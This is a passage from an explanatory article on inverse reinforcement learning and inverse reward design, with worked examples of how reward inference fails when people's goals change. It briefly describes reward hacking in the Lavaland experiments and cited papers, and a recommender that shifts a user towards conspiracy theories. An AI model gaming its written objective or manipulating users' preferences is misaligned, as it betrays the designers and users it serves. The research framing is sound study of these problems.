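# Predicting what people will do when their goals change: human models for reward and intent inference

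## How machines infer goals from behaviour, and what it means for a goal to change

Goal inference is working out what a person wants from what the person does. People do it all day without effort, for instance when they step aside for a stranger in a corridor. Machines need to do it too when they share a space or a job with people. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022), in *Modeling Human Behavior*, describe self-driving cars that anticipate pedestrians and other drivers, and robots that predict people's movements to meet them or keep out of their way. Many of these methods assume that people act, more or less well, to get what they want, and use that assumption to work backwards from people's actions to their goals.

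Economists were estimating preferences from sequences of choices by the 1980s. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to computer science in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that the two independently developed much the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting route recommendations were 16 to 24 per cent better by the project's own measure of quality.

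People also change their minds, and most of these methods don't account for this. Understanding why, and how to fix it, requires a description of how someone acts over time, a rule for how their goals lead to actions, and a way to reverse that rule to infer goals from actions.

### The Markov decision process

A visitor stands in the middle of a long room, ten steps from the door in each end wall, and means to leave by one of them. The standard formal description of her situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. The states are the possible situations, which here are her positions in the room. The actions are what she can do, which is step left or right. The transitions give the probability of each next state after each action. On a dry floor, a step left always takes her one place to the left, but on ice it might not. The reward function assigns a number to each action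 in each state. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) studied how people infer each other's goals, using mazes in which every move carries a small penalty until the walker reaches her goal. This example uses the same rule, with a penalty of 1 per step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the visitor got there. The state must therefore include anything in her past that still matters. What the state includes affects what counts as a change of goal.

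A goal such as "the left door" is a very simple reward function. A more detailed one might also weigh speed against comfort, or penalize walking across the rug.

Rewards arrive step by step, but a sensible person looks further ahead than the next step. The value of an action, usually written Q, adds the reward it brings at once to the rewards that the best continuation would bring:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

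Here s is the present state, a is the action and r is the reward. The sum runs over possible next states s′, p is the probability of reaching each, and V(s′) is the best total reward obtainable from there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, though for a short walk it can be set to 1. Each step has a reward of −1. If the visitor wants the left door, a step left leaves nine more steps and so has a value of −10, while a step right leaves eleven and has a value of −12.

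### From wants to actions

If people always took the action of highest value, a single step to the right would rule out the left door for good. Real people dither, misjudge distances and swerve round chairs. The usual remedy is Boltzmann-rational choice, a human model in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b, g))

The letter g stands for the goal, and the sum runs over every available action b so that the probabilities add up to 1. P(action) is therefore proportional to exp(β × value). The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0, the visitor is equally likely to step left or right, whatever she wants. With the two-point gap in value, she steps towards her own door with probability 0.8 at β = 0.69 and 0.98 at β = 2. As β increases further, the probability of a wrong step approaches 0.

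β can be interpreted in several ways. Early Bayesian work on IRL treated the randomness as error. Rawat and Rust explain that economists treat the person as choosing perfectly, for reasons the observer can only partly see. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the same formula by assuming that the person settles for a result within some margin of the best, with a wider margin giving a lower β. That the formula is the same under each interpretation helps explain why it is still used. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adopts it as the standard model of the person giving demonstrations. But the interpretation matters when behaviour becomes erratic, because a fall in β could mean that the person is being careless or that something the observer left out of the model has begun to matter to them.

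### From actions back to wants

Now reverse the direction. An observer, which may be a person or a program, sees the visitor move and wants to know which door she is making for. It starts with a belief, a probability for each possible goal, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

In this example, the visitor is at first equally likely to want either door, and β is 0.69. She steps left, which has probability 0.8 if she wants the left door and 0.2 if she wants the right one. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the left door and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the right. Dividing each by their total, 0.50, makes them sum to 1 and gives a probability of 0.8 that she wants the left door, up from 0.5. A second step left raises it to 0.94 and a third to 0.985, because each step multiplies the odds by four.

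To predict the visitor's next step, the observer works out how likely that step is under each goal, then averages the results, weighting each goal by how likely it believes that goal to be. After one step left, the probability that she steps left again is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An observer that considered only the more likely door would predict 0.8, which is overconfident.

The field has separate names for the tasks in this example:

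- Intent inference is estimating a person's current goal from what she is doing, usually while she is still doing it and often from a short list of candidates.
- IRL is working out a reward function from observed behaviour, typically from a whole record of it.
- Behaviour prediction is estimating what she will do next. It need not pass through goals at all.

Imitation learning copies the link from situations to actions without inferring a goal. Inferring the goal helps when circumstances change. If someone blocks the visitor's straight path to the left door, a model that copied her habit still predicts that she will walk into the obstacle, while a model that has inferred her goal can compute the new best route.

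The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls IRL inherently ill-posed, because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In the choice formula, for example, doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. That ambiguity doesn't affect predictions, but others do. Rawat and Rust describe families of reward functions that imply identical behaviour in one environment and different behaviour once the transitions change. A reward function can therefore fit every recorded step and still mispredict behaviour in a new environment.

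Jeon and colleagues show that the same formula can also apply to evidence other than footsteps, such as a spoken instruction, a push on a robot's arm or a press of the off switch, because each is something the person chose over alternatives. It also covers the objective a designer writes down for a machine, which inverse reward design treats as evidence of what she intended rather than a definitive statement of it.

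### What can change, and what only seems to

Changes in what a person wants differ in speed and in cause, and an observer needs different evidence to catch each.

The fastest kind of goal change is the goal switch, an abrupt move from one goal to another within a single task. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mason laying bricks while a robot mixes cement and brings sand and water. When a rainstorm stops the outdoor work, the crew goes inside to put up drywall. The site is too noisy for talk, so the robot can learn of the new goal only by seeing the mason reach for drywall screws. Within seconds, most of what it had inferred about his next move is out of date, although the water it brought can still be used to rinse tools.

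Preference drift is slower. Over weeks or years, a person comes to like different food or company, and no single action shows when the change happened. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gathers several causes from philosophy and psychology. People adapt to what is available to them, learn from experience what they enjoy, and sometimes try to change their own preferences, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it better. As preferences drift, older evidence about what a person wants gradually becomes less reliable.

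A life event such as an illness or the birth of a child can permanently change many of a person's wants at once. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who develops health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her latest request is plainly the better guide to what she will eat tonight, but it is much less clear which request the assistant should follow to help her, so an accurate prediction does not by itself settle what a helpful system should do.

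In the remaining kind of change, the system itself changes the person's goal, quickly or slowly. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender shows Bob conspiracy theories, which he does not want at first but does want after being exposed to them. His clicks from then on are partly a result of the recommender's influence, so it is a mistake to treat them as evidence of what he wanted all along.

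Much behaviour that looks like a change of goal has another explanation. Baker and colleagues begin with a woman walking down a street who stops, turns and runs back the other way. She may have changed her mind, she may have completed a subgoal, such as posting a letter, and then set off for her original destination, or she may just be erratic. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes a cyclist who gets a flat tyre on the way to meet a friend. The cyclist's immediate goal becomes repairing the tyre, but the overall goal is still to meet the friend. An observer who missed this would correctly predict the repair but not what the cyclist does afterwards.

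A changed belief can produce the same turn. If the visitor reads a notice saying that the left door is locked, she will walk to the right one, though her goal is still to get out. Limited skill and foresight can also make a goal seem to have changed. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan only a little way ahead. In one of its puzzles, the player walks towards a blue gem but has to go back for a key needed at the second door. In another, the player uses a key too early and can never reach the gem. Both players planned poorly, but their goal stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues mention a starker case from chess, in which a method that assumes competence may infer that a weak player is trying to lose. If that player improved by taking lessons, the same method would wrongly infer that the player's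 goal had changed.

Researchers have not agreed on whether hunger changes a person's goals. *Causality in the human niche* counts it as a source of changing goals, since someone who has eaten stops looking for food. Carroll and colleagues find it debatable whether a person who does not want breakfast just after eating it has a new reward function. An MDP can represent either view. If the state includes hunger, one fixed reward function covers both the search for food and its end; otherwise, the goal appears to switch several times a day. Whether a goal has changed therefore depends partly on what the modeller includes in the state.

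One could go further and put the person's whole outlook into the state, so that nothing counts as a change of reward. Carroll and colleagues reject this as a solution to their own problem because it does not settle whether the system should serve Alice as she was or as she is now. The approach is sound for prediction, but the observer cannot see a person's outlook as it can see her location, so it still has to infer that outlook and model how it changes.

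### One reward function for every observation

The place where most methods rule change out is easy to miss, because it consists of a missing subscript. Write θ for the parameters of the reward function, the numbers that say which door the visitor wants or how much she minds hills. Given a record of states and actions at times t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, Bayesian IRL computes

P(θ | record) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(a_t | s_t, θ)

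where Π means that the probabilities of all the actions are multiplied together. The action carries a time index, and so does the state. The reward parameter θ carries none. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets the calculation out in this form, with a single reward function in every factor. The likelihood in Rawat and Rust has the same shape and multiplies over individuals as well, so in its basic form one θ must explain different people as well as different days. In the planning model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues the plan has a time index, but the goal is a single draw made before the first move.

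The static-preference assumption is that one fixed reward function explains all of a person's behaviour. Carroll and colleagues find it throughout existing methods for aligning AI systems with people, and Ghose and colleagues report that most work on robots inferring human intent shares it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* allows that it is reasonable when a system deals with someone only over a fairly short time. The mason example shows that it can fail even then, if the person's goal changes during the stretch of behaviour the observer is pooling.

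Suppose the visitor in the long room walks nine steps left, then remembers her umbrella and walks nine steps right. Each step left multiplies the odds on the left door by four, and each step right divides them by four, so she ends in the middle with the belief back at 0.5. A bystander who saw her last nine steps would strongly expect her to continue to the right-hand door. The fixed-goal observer assigns equal probability to a step left or right, because it multiplies the evidence from all her steps regardless of order, so the oldest step counts as much as the latest. Letting it estimate β as well makes matters worse, because the value that best fits nine steps each way is zero, which would mean she walks at random.

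Adding the missing index, so that θ becomes θ_t, lets the goal change, but the observer also needs an assumption about how likely a goal is to last from one step to the next. If her goal were drawn independently at each step, a step right would put the belief in the right door at 0.8 regardless of her earlier steps, and would give no evidence about her goal at the next one. The observer reached 0.985 after three steps only because it treated them as evidence about the same goal. An assumption about how long goals last would let it keep some of that confidence and still detect that she now wants the umbrella.

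## Inverse reward design when the designer's objective has changed

Inverse reward design (IRD) treats a written reward function as an incomplete description of what the designer wants. It guards against what she forgot to write down, but does not account for later changes in what she wants. Suppose she writes a reward function for a robot in January, checks that the robot behaves well, and leaves it running for a year. Her wishes may change during that time, but the reward function will stay the same. An observer who misses a walker's change of goal can soon correct the mistake by watching her next few steps, whereas an unchanged reward function provides no new evidence.

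### The proxy as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target across grass lawns and dirt paths. Her reward function encourages speed and discourages driving on grass. She never imagined that the robot would meet lava, so she included no penalty for it, and the robot may drive straight into any lava it meets.

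Inverse reward design (IRD) starts from how people write reward functions. A designer tries a version, watches what the robot does in a few settings, adjusts the numbers and stops once the behaviour looks right. The resulting proxy reward is good evidence that she approves of the behaviour it produces in those settings, but weak evidence about anything else. IRD therefore assumes that she is more likely to write proxies that produce better behaviour in the training settings, as judged by the true reward she has in mind.

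To make this precise, describe each route ξ by its features, such as the number of steps, grass cells and lava cells, and call that list f(ξ). A reward function is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and a route's reward is the weighted sum w · f(ξ). Write w̃ for the proxy weights, w* for the true ones, and F(w̃) for the average features of the robot's routes in the training setting when it optimizes the proxy. Then

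P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w* · F(w̃))

This is Boltzmann-rational choice again, with the designer choosing a reward function where the visitor in the long room chose a step. The parameter β now sets how good she is at reward design. Bayes' rule turns the formula round to give a belief about the true weights:

P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · F(w̃)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(β · w · F(v))

The sum runs over every proxy v that she could have written.

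In an invented example, a lawn lies between the robot and its target. Going round has a reward of −4. Crossing has a reward of −1 if the designer cares little about grass and −7 if she cares a lot. She can write a lenient proxy, which sends the robot across, or a strict one, which sends it round. With β at 0.98, the formula gives a designer who cares little about grass a probability of exp(−0.98) / (exp(−0.98) + exp(−3.92)) = 0.95 of writing the lenient proxy. For a designer who cares a lot, the probability is 0.05. If both possibilities start out equally likely and she writes the lenient proxy, the probability that she cares little about grass rises to 95 per cent.

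If we add a weight for lava, it drops out of the calculation. The training map has no lava, so every proxy leads to routes with a lava count of zero, and the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z. The proxy therefore doesn't change the robot's prior belief about lava, even if the designer happened to set the proxy's lava weight to zero.

### The sum over proxies she did not write

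The normalizing constant Z(w) makes the calculation hard. It is needed to compare the proxy she wrote with all the others she might have written, possibly infinitely many, and finding F(v) for each one means solving a planning problem to predict what the robot would do. Leaving Z out would distort the answer, because a candidate reward function that gives a high reward for every possible route would score highly even though it gives the designer no reason to prefer this proxy to any other.

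Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One draws a finite sample of proxies, solves the planning problem for each and adds up the results. It worked better when they also put the candidate w itself into the sample. The other borrows its constant from a standard form of IRL, known as maximum-entropy IRL, and sums over routes instead of proxies:

Z(w) = (Σ exp(w · f(ξ)))^β

In effect, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, then runs ordinary IRL as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times. This makes sense because IRD treats a proxy as evidence of which behaviour is good in the training setting.

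### Planning for the worst sampled reward

The robot still has to turn its belief into a route. Maximizing expected reward is the obvious choice, but with weighted sums it amounts to planning with the average weights, which throws away the uncertainty about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weight lists w_1, w_2 and so on from the belief, and pick the route whose worst score across the set is highest:

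ξ* = argmax_ξ min_i w_i · f(ξ)

If some of the sampled lists penalize lava heavily and others reward it, the penalty decides, and the robot goes round.

"Inverse Reward Design" also tests a more pessimistic method, which takes the worst case separately at each step of the route, and finds it substantially more robust. The paper's explanation is that taking the worst case over the whole route requires a single sampled list of rewards to contain the worst case for every terrain at once, while the worst case for any one terrain probably appears somewhere among the samples.

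Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding the same amounts to the features of every route never changes a plan based on averages, but it can reverse a worst-case plan because the addition is worth more under some sampled weights than under others. The average features of the robot's behaviour in training worked best as the reference point in the paper's comparison. With this reference point, the robot tries to do what the proxy reward made it do in training whenever it is in doubt. This is a sensible way to avoid lava, but it works poorly if the designer no longer wants the training behaviour.

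### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two robots in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. One optimized the proxy literally, and the other used IRD and worst-case planning. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test map was 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which each robot touched lava.

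The experiment had four versions. In the simplest, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. Another gave it two sensors that agreed throughout training but disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. This imitates reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the written objective in a way the designer did not intend. The two harder versions replaced the terrain labels with 50 numbers for each cell. In these, the designer wanted to award 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one she fitted a linear formula to 1,000 sample readings, and in the other she trained a classifier to recognize the three terrains she knew about.

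IRD reduced contact with lava in both simpler versions and did about as well with the linear formula. The classifier was much harder for every method because it was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target. These are toy maps with simulated designers, but the results support the claim that one inference method can deal with both a forgotten hazard and a misleading sensor. In every version, the map changed between training and test while the true reward stayed the same.

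Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several other limits, but a change in the designer's objective is not among them. A robot that avoids whatever is unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as the lava. The method is slow because it has to solve so many planning problems. The prior must include something close to the true reward, and if the features are badly chosen, no weighted sum of them may come close. The model treats the designer's errors as independent, although real designers may err systematically. The method had also not yet been tested in a study with people. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key next step.

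### A year-old proxy

IRD's uncertainty depends on what the training map contained, not on how much time has passed. Lava was missing from the map, so the belief about lava stays as wide as the prior. Grass covered almost a third of it, and different proxies would have sent the robot along different routes, so the proxy is strong evidence about grass. If the designer takes up gardening in June and changes her mind about grass, the robot is already confident about that terrain, and IRD gives it no new reason to hedge.

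The lawn can serve again as an illustration. Suppose that each month the designer has a 10 per cent chance of moving from whichever view of grass she holds to the other. In January her proxy produced a 95 per cent belief that grass matters little. That is still her view in February if she held it and kept it, or held the other view and moved, which gives 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. Repeating the step for n months gives

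P(grass matters little) = 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8ⁿ

| Months since the proxy | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief allowing for change | 95% | 86% | 73% | 62% | 53% |
| Belief under static IRD | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

After a year, the proxy is almost worthless as evidence about her present view of grass.

Suppose she now writes the strict proxy, which favours "grass matters a lot" by 19 to 1. Static IRD multiplies this by the 19 to 1 in the other direction and arrives at even odds, as if she had written neither proxy. A model that keeps track of the dates starts from 53 to 47 and ends with a 94 per cent belief in the new view. It also gives a 94 per cent probability that she held the old view when she wrote the old proxy. Static IRD has to treat one of the two proxies as a mistake, whereas the model with dates gives an 89 per cent probability that she changed her mind.

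A robot that did no inference and took the latest reward function literally would do better here than static IRD. Engineers normally replace an old reward function with the new one, so this robot would go round the lawn from the first day. Static IRD uses more evidence by combining the two proxies, but without dates it can't presume that the later one replaces the earlier one.

Worst-case planning reduces the problem. If the robot is 95 per cent confident that grass carries no heavy penalty and draws 50 weight lists from that belief, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one list penalizes grass heavily, and the robot may then keep off the lawn from the start. This protection depends partly on how many lists the robot happens to draw, and it fades as evidence accumulates. After two lenient proxies, the odds against a heavy penalty are 361 to 1, and the chance of drawing a list that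 contains one falls to 13 per cent. Worst-case planning also doesn't help a designer who used to mind about grass and no longer does, because her robot will keep taking the long way round.

### Pooling proxies and answers

Several later methods deliberately collect more than one statement from the designer, which makes the question of dates more pressing. Tuning one reward function for many settings is tedious, because a change that fixes one setting often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each setting instead, and then combine them:

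P(w | w̃_1, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × Π P(w̃_i | w, M_i)

M_i is the setting for which the designer wrote proxy i. As with the visitor's footsteps, the true reward w has no index, so the order of the proxies doesn't affect the result.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method, called independent reward design, in user studies where thirty people tuned rewards for a grid world and sixty for a robot arm moving near a vase and a person. On average, it took 51.4 per cent less time than writing one reward function for all settings, and the results had 69.8 per cent less regret in new settings. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. The researchers showed participants the route to aim for, which came from a hidden reward function, so the study had a known right answer and nobody's objective could change halfway through.

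In follow-up tests, the advantage was clearest when each setting contained three or four of the five terrain types. Old proxies could also do the most harm in this case, because if only some of the settings contain grass, only some of the proxies are informative about it, and those may be the oldest.

In active IRD, the system asks the designer questions instead of waiting for proxies. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. Its designer adjusts the reward function until the assistant picks the right flight, a nonstop daytime one for $7. She dislikes overnight flights but forgets to penalize them, since the assistant never wrongly chose one in training, and later it books one. To uncover this dislike, which even her best proxy could not reveal, the system asks her to choose between two reward functions that would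 each pick a flight other than her favourite, one of them overnight.

The system selects the question with the highest expected information gain, whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers. After as few as five answers, questions with a small set of options led to better behaviour in new settings than full IRD, even when the questions were chosen at random. Choosing them actively did substantially better. The true reward was the same in every setting, and the simulated designers answered according to the choice model and β that the system used for inference, so the tests measure how well the questions work when the human model is right.

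This selection rule is a problem if the designer's wishes can change, because static active IRD favours other questions over those it has already settled. In the lawn example, with the belief at 95 per cent, asking the designer to choose between the two proxies again would yield an expected 0.17 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. After one more answer in agreement, the figure would drop to 0.01. If the belief had been allowed to decay to 53 per cent over the year, the same question would yield an expected 0.71 bits.

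*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) comes closest to how engineers work over time. A designer of a self-driving car revises its reward function whenever a new traffic scene exposes a fault. The paper's system speeds this up by proposing informative scenes, which tend to be ones where the current reward fails. In a study with 14 robotics experts, the proposed scenes led to fewer driving violations than random or conspicuously crowded scenes. Some of the most useful scenes involved near misses that broke none of the study's seven rules.

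In the formal model, the set of scenes changes from round to round, while the true reward is a hidden part of the state that stays fixed. When the designer rewrites her reward function to cover every scene so far, the system multiplies the new version into the belief produced by the old ones instead of replacing them. If she adds a feature, the system recomputes its belief from all the proxy reward functions it has received, giving the oldest full weight.

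Sometimes two pieces of evidence about what a person wants conflict so badly that multiplying their likelihoods gives a nonsensical answer. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, take the case of a woman who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Any single reward function makes one of these facts very improbable, so after normalization the robot may favour a reward function that neither fact supports. Their method, Multitask IRD, keeps a wider range of reward functions plausible. It simulates behaviour that follows two reward functions, one based on her words and one on her actions, in randomly chosen proportions, and infers a reward function to match each mixture. A cautious robot should then make only the dough, which both cake and toast require.

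They prove that following any reward function in this broader belief does at least as well, judged by the true reward, as following the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is useful when either source might be mistaken. But two proxies written a year apart may both have been right when she wrote them, so they should be treated less equally. The random proportions have adjustable parameters, so one could favour the newer proxy, but deciding by how much would again require an assumption about how fast her wishes change.

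### Newer methods, same fixed target

Recent work relaxes several of IRD's assumptions but still assumes a single true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) drops the assumption that the proxy reward works well in training. Its method learns a correction to the proxy from a person's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours, and needs substantially fewer choices than methods that learn a reward function from scratch. It adds new choices to the data each round and never discards old ones.

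The fitting procedure also discourages any correction on pairs where the original proxy agreed with the person. This protects the parts she got right as long as her objective stays fixed. If she changes her mind, though, the procedure would discourage the correction she now wants on pairs where she used to agree with the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reduce this pressure in later rounds in case their assumptions about the proxy are wrong, but her old choices stay in the data.

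Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, develop the idea of planning for the worst reward. They start from a reference policy, an existing rule for choosing actions, and consider every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy reward in the situations this policy visits. They then train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions. In five test environments, this gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that optimized a single proxy and penalized departures from the reference policy.

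Lava closely corresponds here to situations the reference policy never reaches, where the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad, and grass to familiar situations, where the correlation ties that reward to the proxy. Liu and colleagues show that the resulting objective trades the proxy reward against a penalty for departing from the reference policy's behaviour. The penalty's relative weight is √(1 − r²) / r, where r is the correlation, so it is 0.48 when r is 0.9 and 1.73 when r is 0.5. Lowering r as a proxy ages would be a simple way to express doubt about the proxy in familiar situations as well as new ones. However, r is constant in their method, and lowering it pushes the system back towards the reference policy, which may itself reflect what the designer used to want.

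In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a more general argument for updating. They study objectives that score outcomes and that a designer fixes in advance. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing such an objective does worse than one acting with no information, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of detail. They propose continual updating, including questions to the designer about uncertain outcomes, as one possible remedy, but leave its analysis to future work. The true reward in their model never changes, but nobody can write all of it down at once. If the designer's wishes also changed, some of what she had written would go out of date.

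### A transition rule and fresh questions

For IRD itself, the repair is short to write down. The true reward gets a time index, and before each new proxy the system updates its belief to allow for change:

P(w_t | earlier proxies) = Σ P(w_t | w_{t−1}) × P(w_{t−1} | earlier proxies)

The sum runs over the reward functions she might have held at the previous date. When a proxy arrives, the system multiplies the resulting belief by the proxy's likelihood, as before. The new term, the transition rule P(w_t | w_{t−1}), gives the probability of moving from one reward function to another between dates. The table above uses this formula with two reward functions and a switch probability of 10 per cent a month.

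A transition rule for the designer's objective would fit naturally into He and Dragan's algorithm. The algorithm represents the belief as a collection of candidate reward functions, weights each by how well it explains the latest proxy, and resamples them in proportion to those weights. In this basic form, a candidate dropped in an early round cannot return, even if later proxies strongly support it. Randomly changing some candidates between rounds according to the transition rule would keep alternatives available.

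The rule alone only makes the robot less sure, so the robot also has to ask the designer new questions. The lawn example shows roughly how often. The wrong choice between crossing and going round is always 3 worse than the right one. When the robot is 95 per cent sure that crossing is right, it crosses, and a reliable answer beforehand would save it 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 on average. After a year without news, the saving is 0.47 × 3 = 1.4. If the designer's trouble in answering counts as 1 on the same scale, asking becomes worthwhile in the fifth month. Each answer also becomes less reliable with time, so the robot should ask again about every five months. With a switch probability of 1 per cent, the interval would be about four and a half years. These figures count the benefit for a single trip, and a robot that crossed the lawn daily should ask sooner.

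The robot's inferences therefore depend on the switch probability, and a designer who writes one or two reward functions a year supplies very little evidence about it. The probability the robot assumes also affects how it interprets each reward function she writes. If it assumes a 1 per cent chance of a switch each month, its belief from her first proxy is still 85 per cent after a year, and the contrary proxy then raises its belief in her new view to 77 per cent, compared with 94 per cent at the higher rate.

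Setting the probability too high also causes problems, particularly with worst-case planning. If any weight can change, every month some of the robot's belief shifts towards reward functions that penalize grass, or even dirt, and a large enough sample will include the worst of them. Eventually the robot treats all familiar terrain much as it treats lava. If its reference point is its starting position, it may not move at all, while if its reference point is its training behaviour, it goes back to imitating the old proxy.

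A single rate for all features is probably wrong. The designer is unlikely to stop caring whether the robot is destroyed, but she might easily change how she weighs grass against time. Mindermann and colleagues already use a question in which the designer sets the weights of a few features while the system holds the others fixed. A dated version could use such questions for the weights most likely to have changed. It would still need testing with designers whose objectives change, which none of these experiments included.

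## How errors in the human model become errors in the inferred goal

In Lavaland, the training map held no evidence about lava, so the robot rightly stayed uncertain about it. A wrong human model is worse, because real evidence then makes the robot confident in the wrong goal. Every human model is wrong somewhere, since nobody has a complete theory of how people choose, and the static-preference assumption is only one possible error. Checking the model's predictions may not catch these errors, because a model can predict well and still have the goal wrong.

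### A goal nobody observes

In a 2017 essay on misspecified models in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her real goal could be right every day, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal and misses two days, it scores worse than the model that gets her preferences backwards. If a short cut to the goal becomes available, she will take it, but the better-scoring model will predict that she keeps doing the boring task.

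Finer detail about behaviour might still favour the right model, since a person working towards an exam studies differently from one who likes studying. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but doubt that it always happens. They cite language modelling, where models that treated a sentence as a chain of words predicted the next word better than models built on its grammatical tree, although linguistic theory supports the tree.

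A model's past accuracy can also be misleading when goals rarely change. If a commuter drives to one office for 99 days and to a new one from day 100, a static model will have predicted almost every trip correctly before its predictions stop being useful.

An observer can also be wrong about what the person knew or could do. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, an observer who assumes she knew may infer that she wanted a walk. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

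In their simulated grid worlds, many errors about which options the person had did no harm, and some kinds cancelled out on average. The robot did worst when the best option in its model was one the person didn't have, and the model also left out options she did have. Its average loss, compared with a robot that knew her real options, was then 2.06, against 0.23 or less for the two most similar kinds of error. Suppose a person has two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot assumes she turned down several shorter, safer routes, it infers that she likes long routes and lava. A robot can mistake a change of options for a change of goal in the same way. If a shop stops stocking the cheap peanuts and the robot doesn't notice, it can infer from her next purchase that she has started to care about packaging.

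Long-term plans are harder still to infer because online services more often have brief records of very many people than a continuous record of one person. Two people doing different things may have different plans, or may be at different stages of the same plan. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to election polls that question a new sample each time. If a candidate gains two points after a speech, perhaps 2 per cent of voters moved to her, or perhaps 6 per cent did while 4 per cent moved away. In the second case 10 per cent of voters switched, but the totals show only the net gain. Snapshots therefore give at best a lower limit on how often people switch, however many there are. Services that do follow individuals for years mainly record what they do online, so the data might include what a student read but not the exam the reading was for.

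Even a model that predicts a person's behaviour perfectly can infer the wrong goal. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about his health. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in a wide range of situations, but an assistant that kept offering him cigarettes would not be helping him. The fitting procedure would not reveal this error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states formally that when a person does not follow the assumed decision model, the reward function implied by her behaviour is still well defined, but it need not be her own.

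### Two goals averaged into a third

When a person's goal changes, a static model can infer a goal she never held. In an invented example, a woman sets her thermostat every evening, wanting 18 degrees for the first fifty evenings and 22 degrees for the next fifty, after a baby arrives. Her settings vary randomly around the temperature she wants, with a standard deviation of one degree. This is Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1 and a reward of −½(a − θ)², where a is the setting and θ is the temperature she wants.

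The single θ that best fits all hundred evenings is the average setting, 20 degrees. With that θ, the static model predicts that she will choose a setting within half a degree of 20 on 38 per cent of evenings, but she does so on about 6 per cent. If β is fitted as well, its best value is 0.2, which means the model treats the conflict between her settings as carelessness.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's choices but is missing from the model's inputs, such as the date of each choice. They prove that if a system uses the standard Boltzmann-type model to fit one score per option to choices between pairs, and all pairs are sampled equally, the scores rank the options by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each option wins.

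Suppose a woman loves burgers for a year, then switches to salad on medical advice. Her opinion of everything else on the menu doesn't change, and the system has the same number of comparisons from each year.

| Dish | Rank in the first year | Rank in the second year | Comparisons won overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger | 1 | 5 | 50% |
| Pasta | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| Soup | 3 | 3 | 50% |
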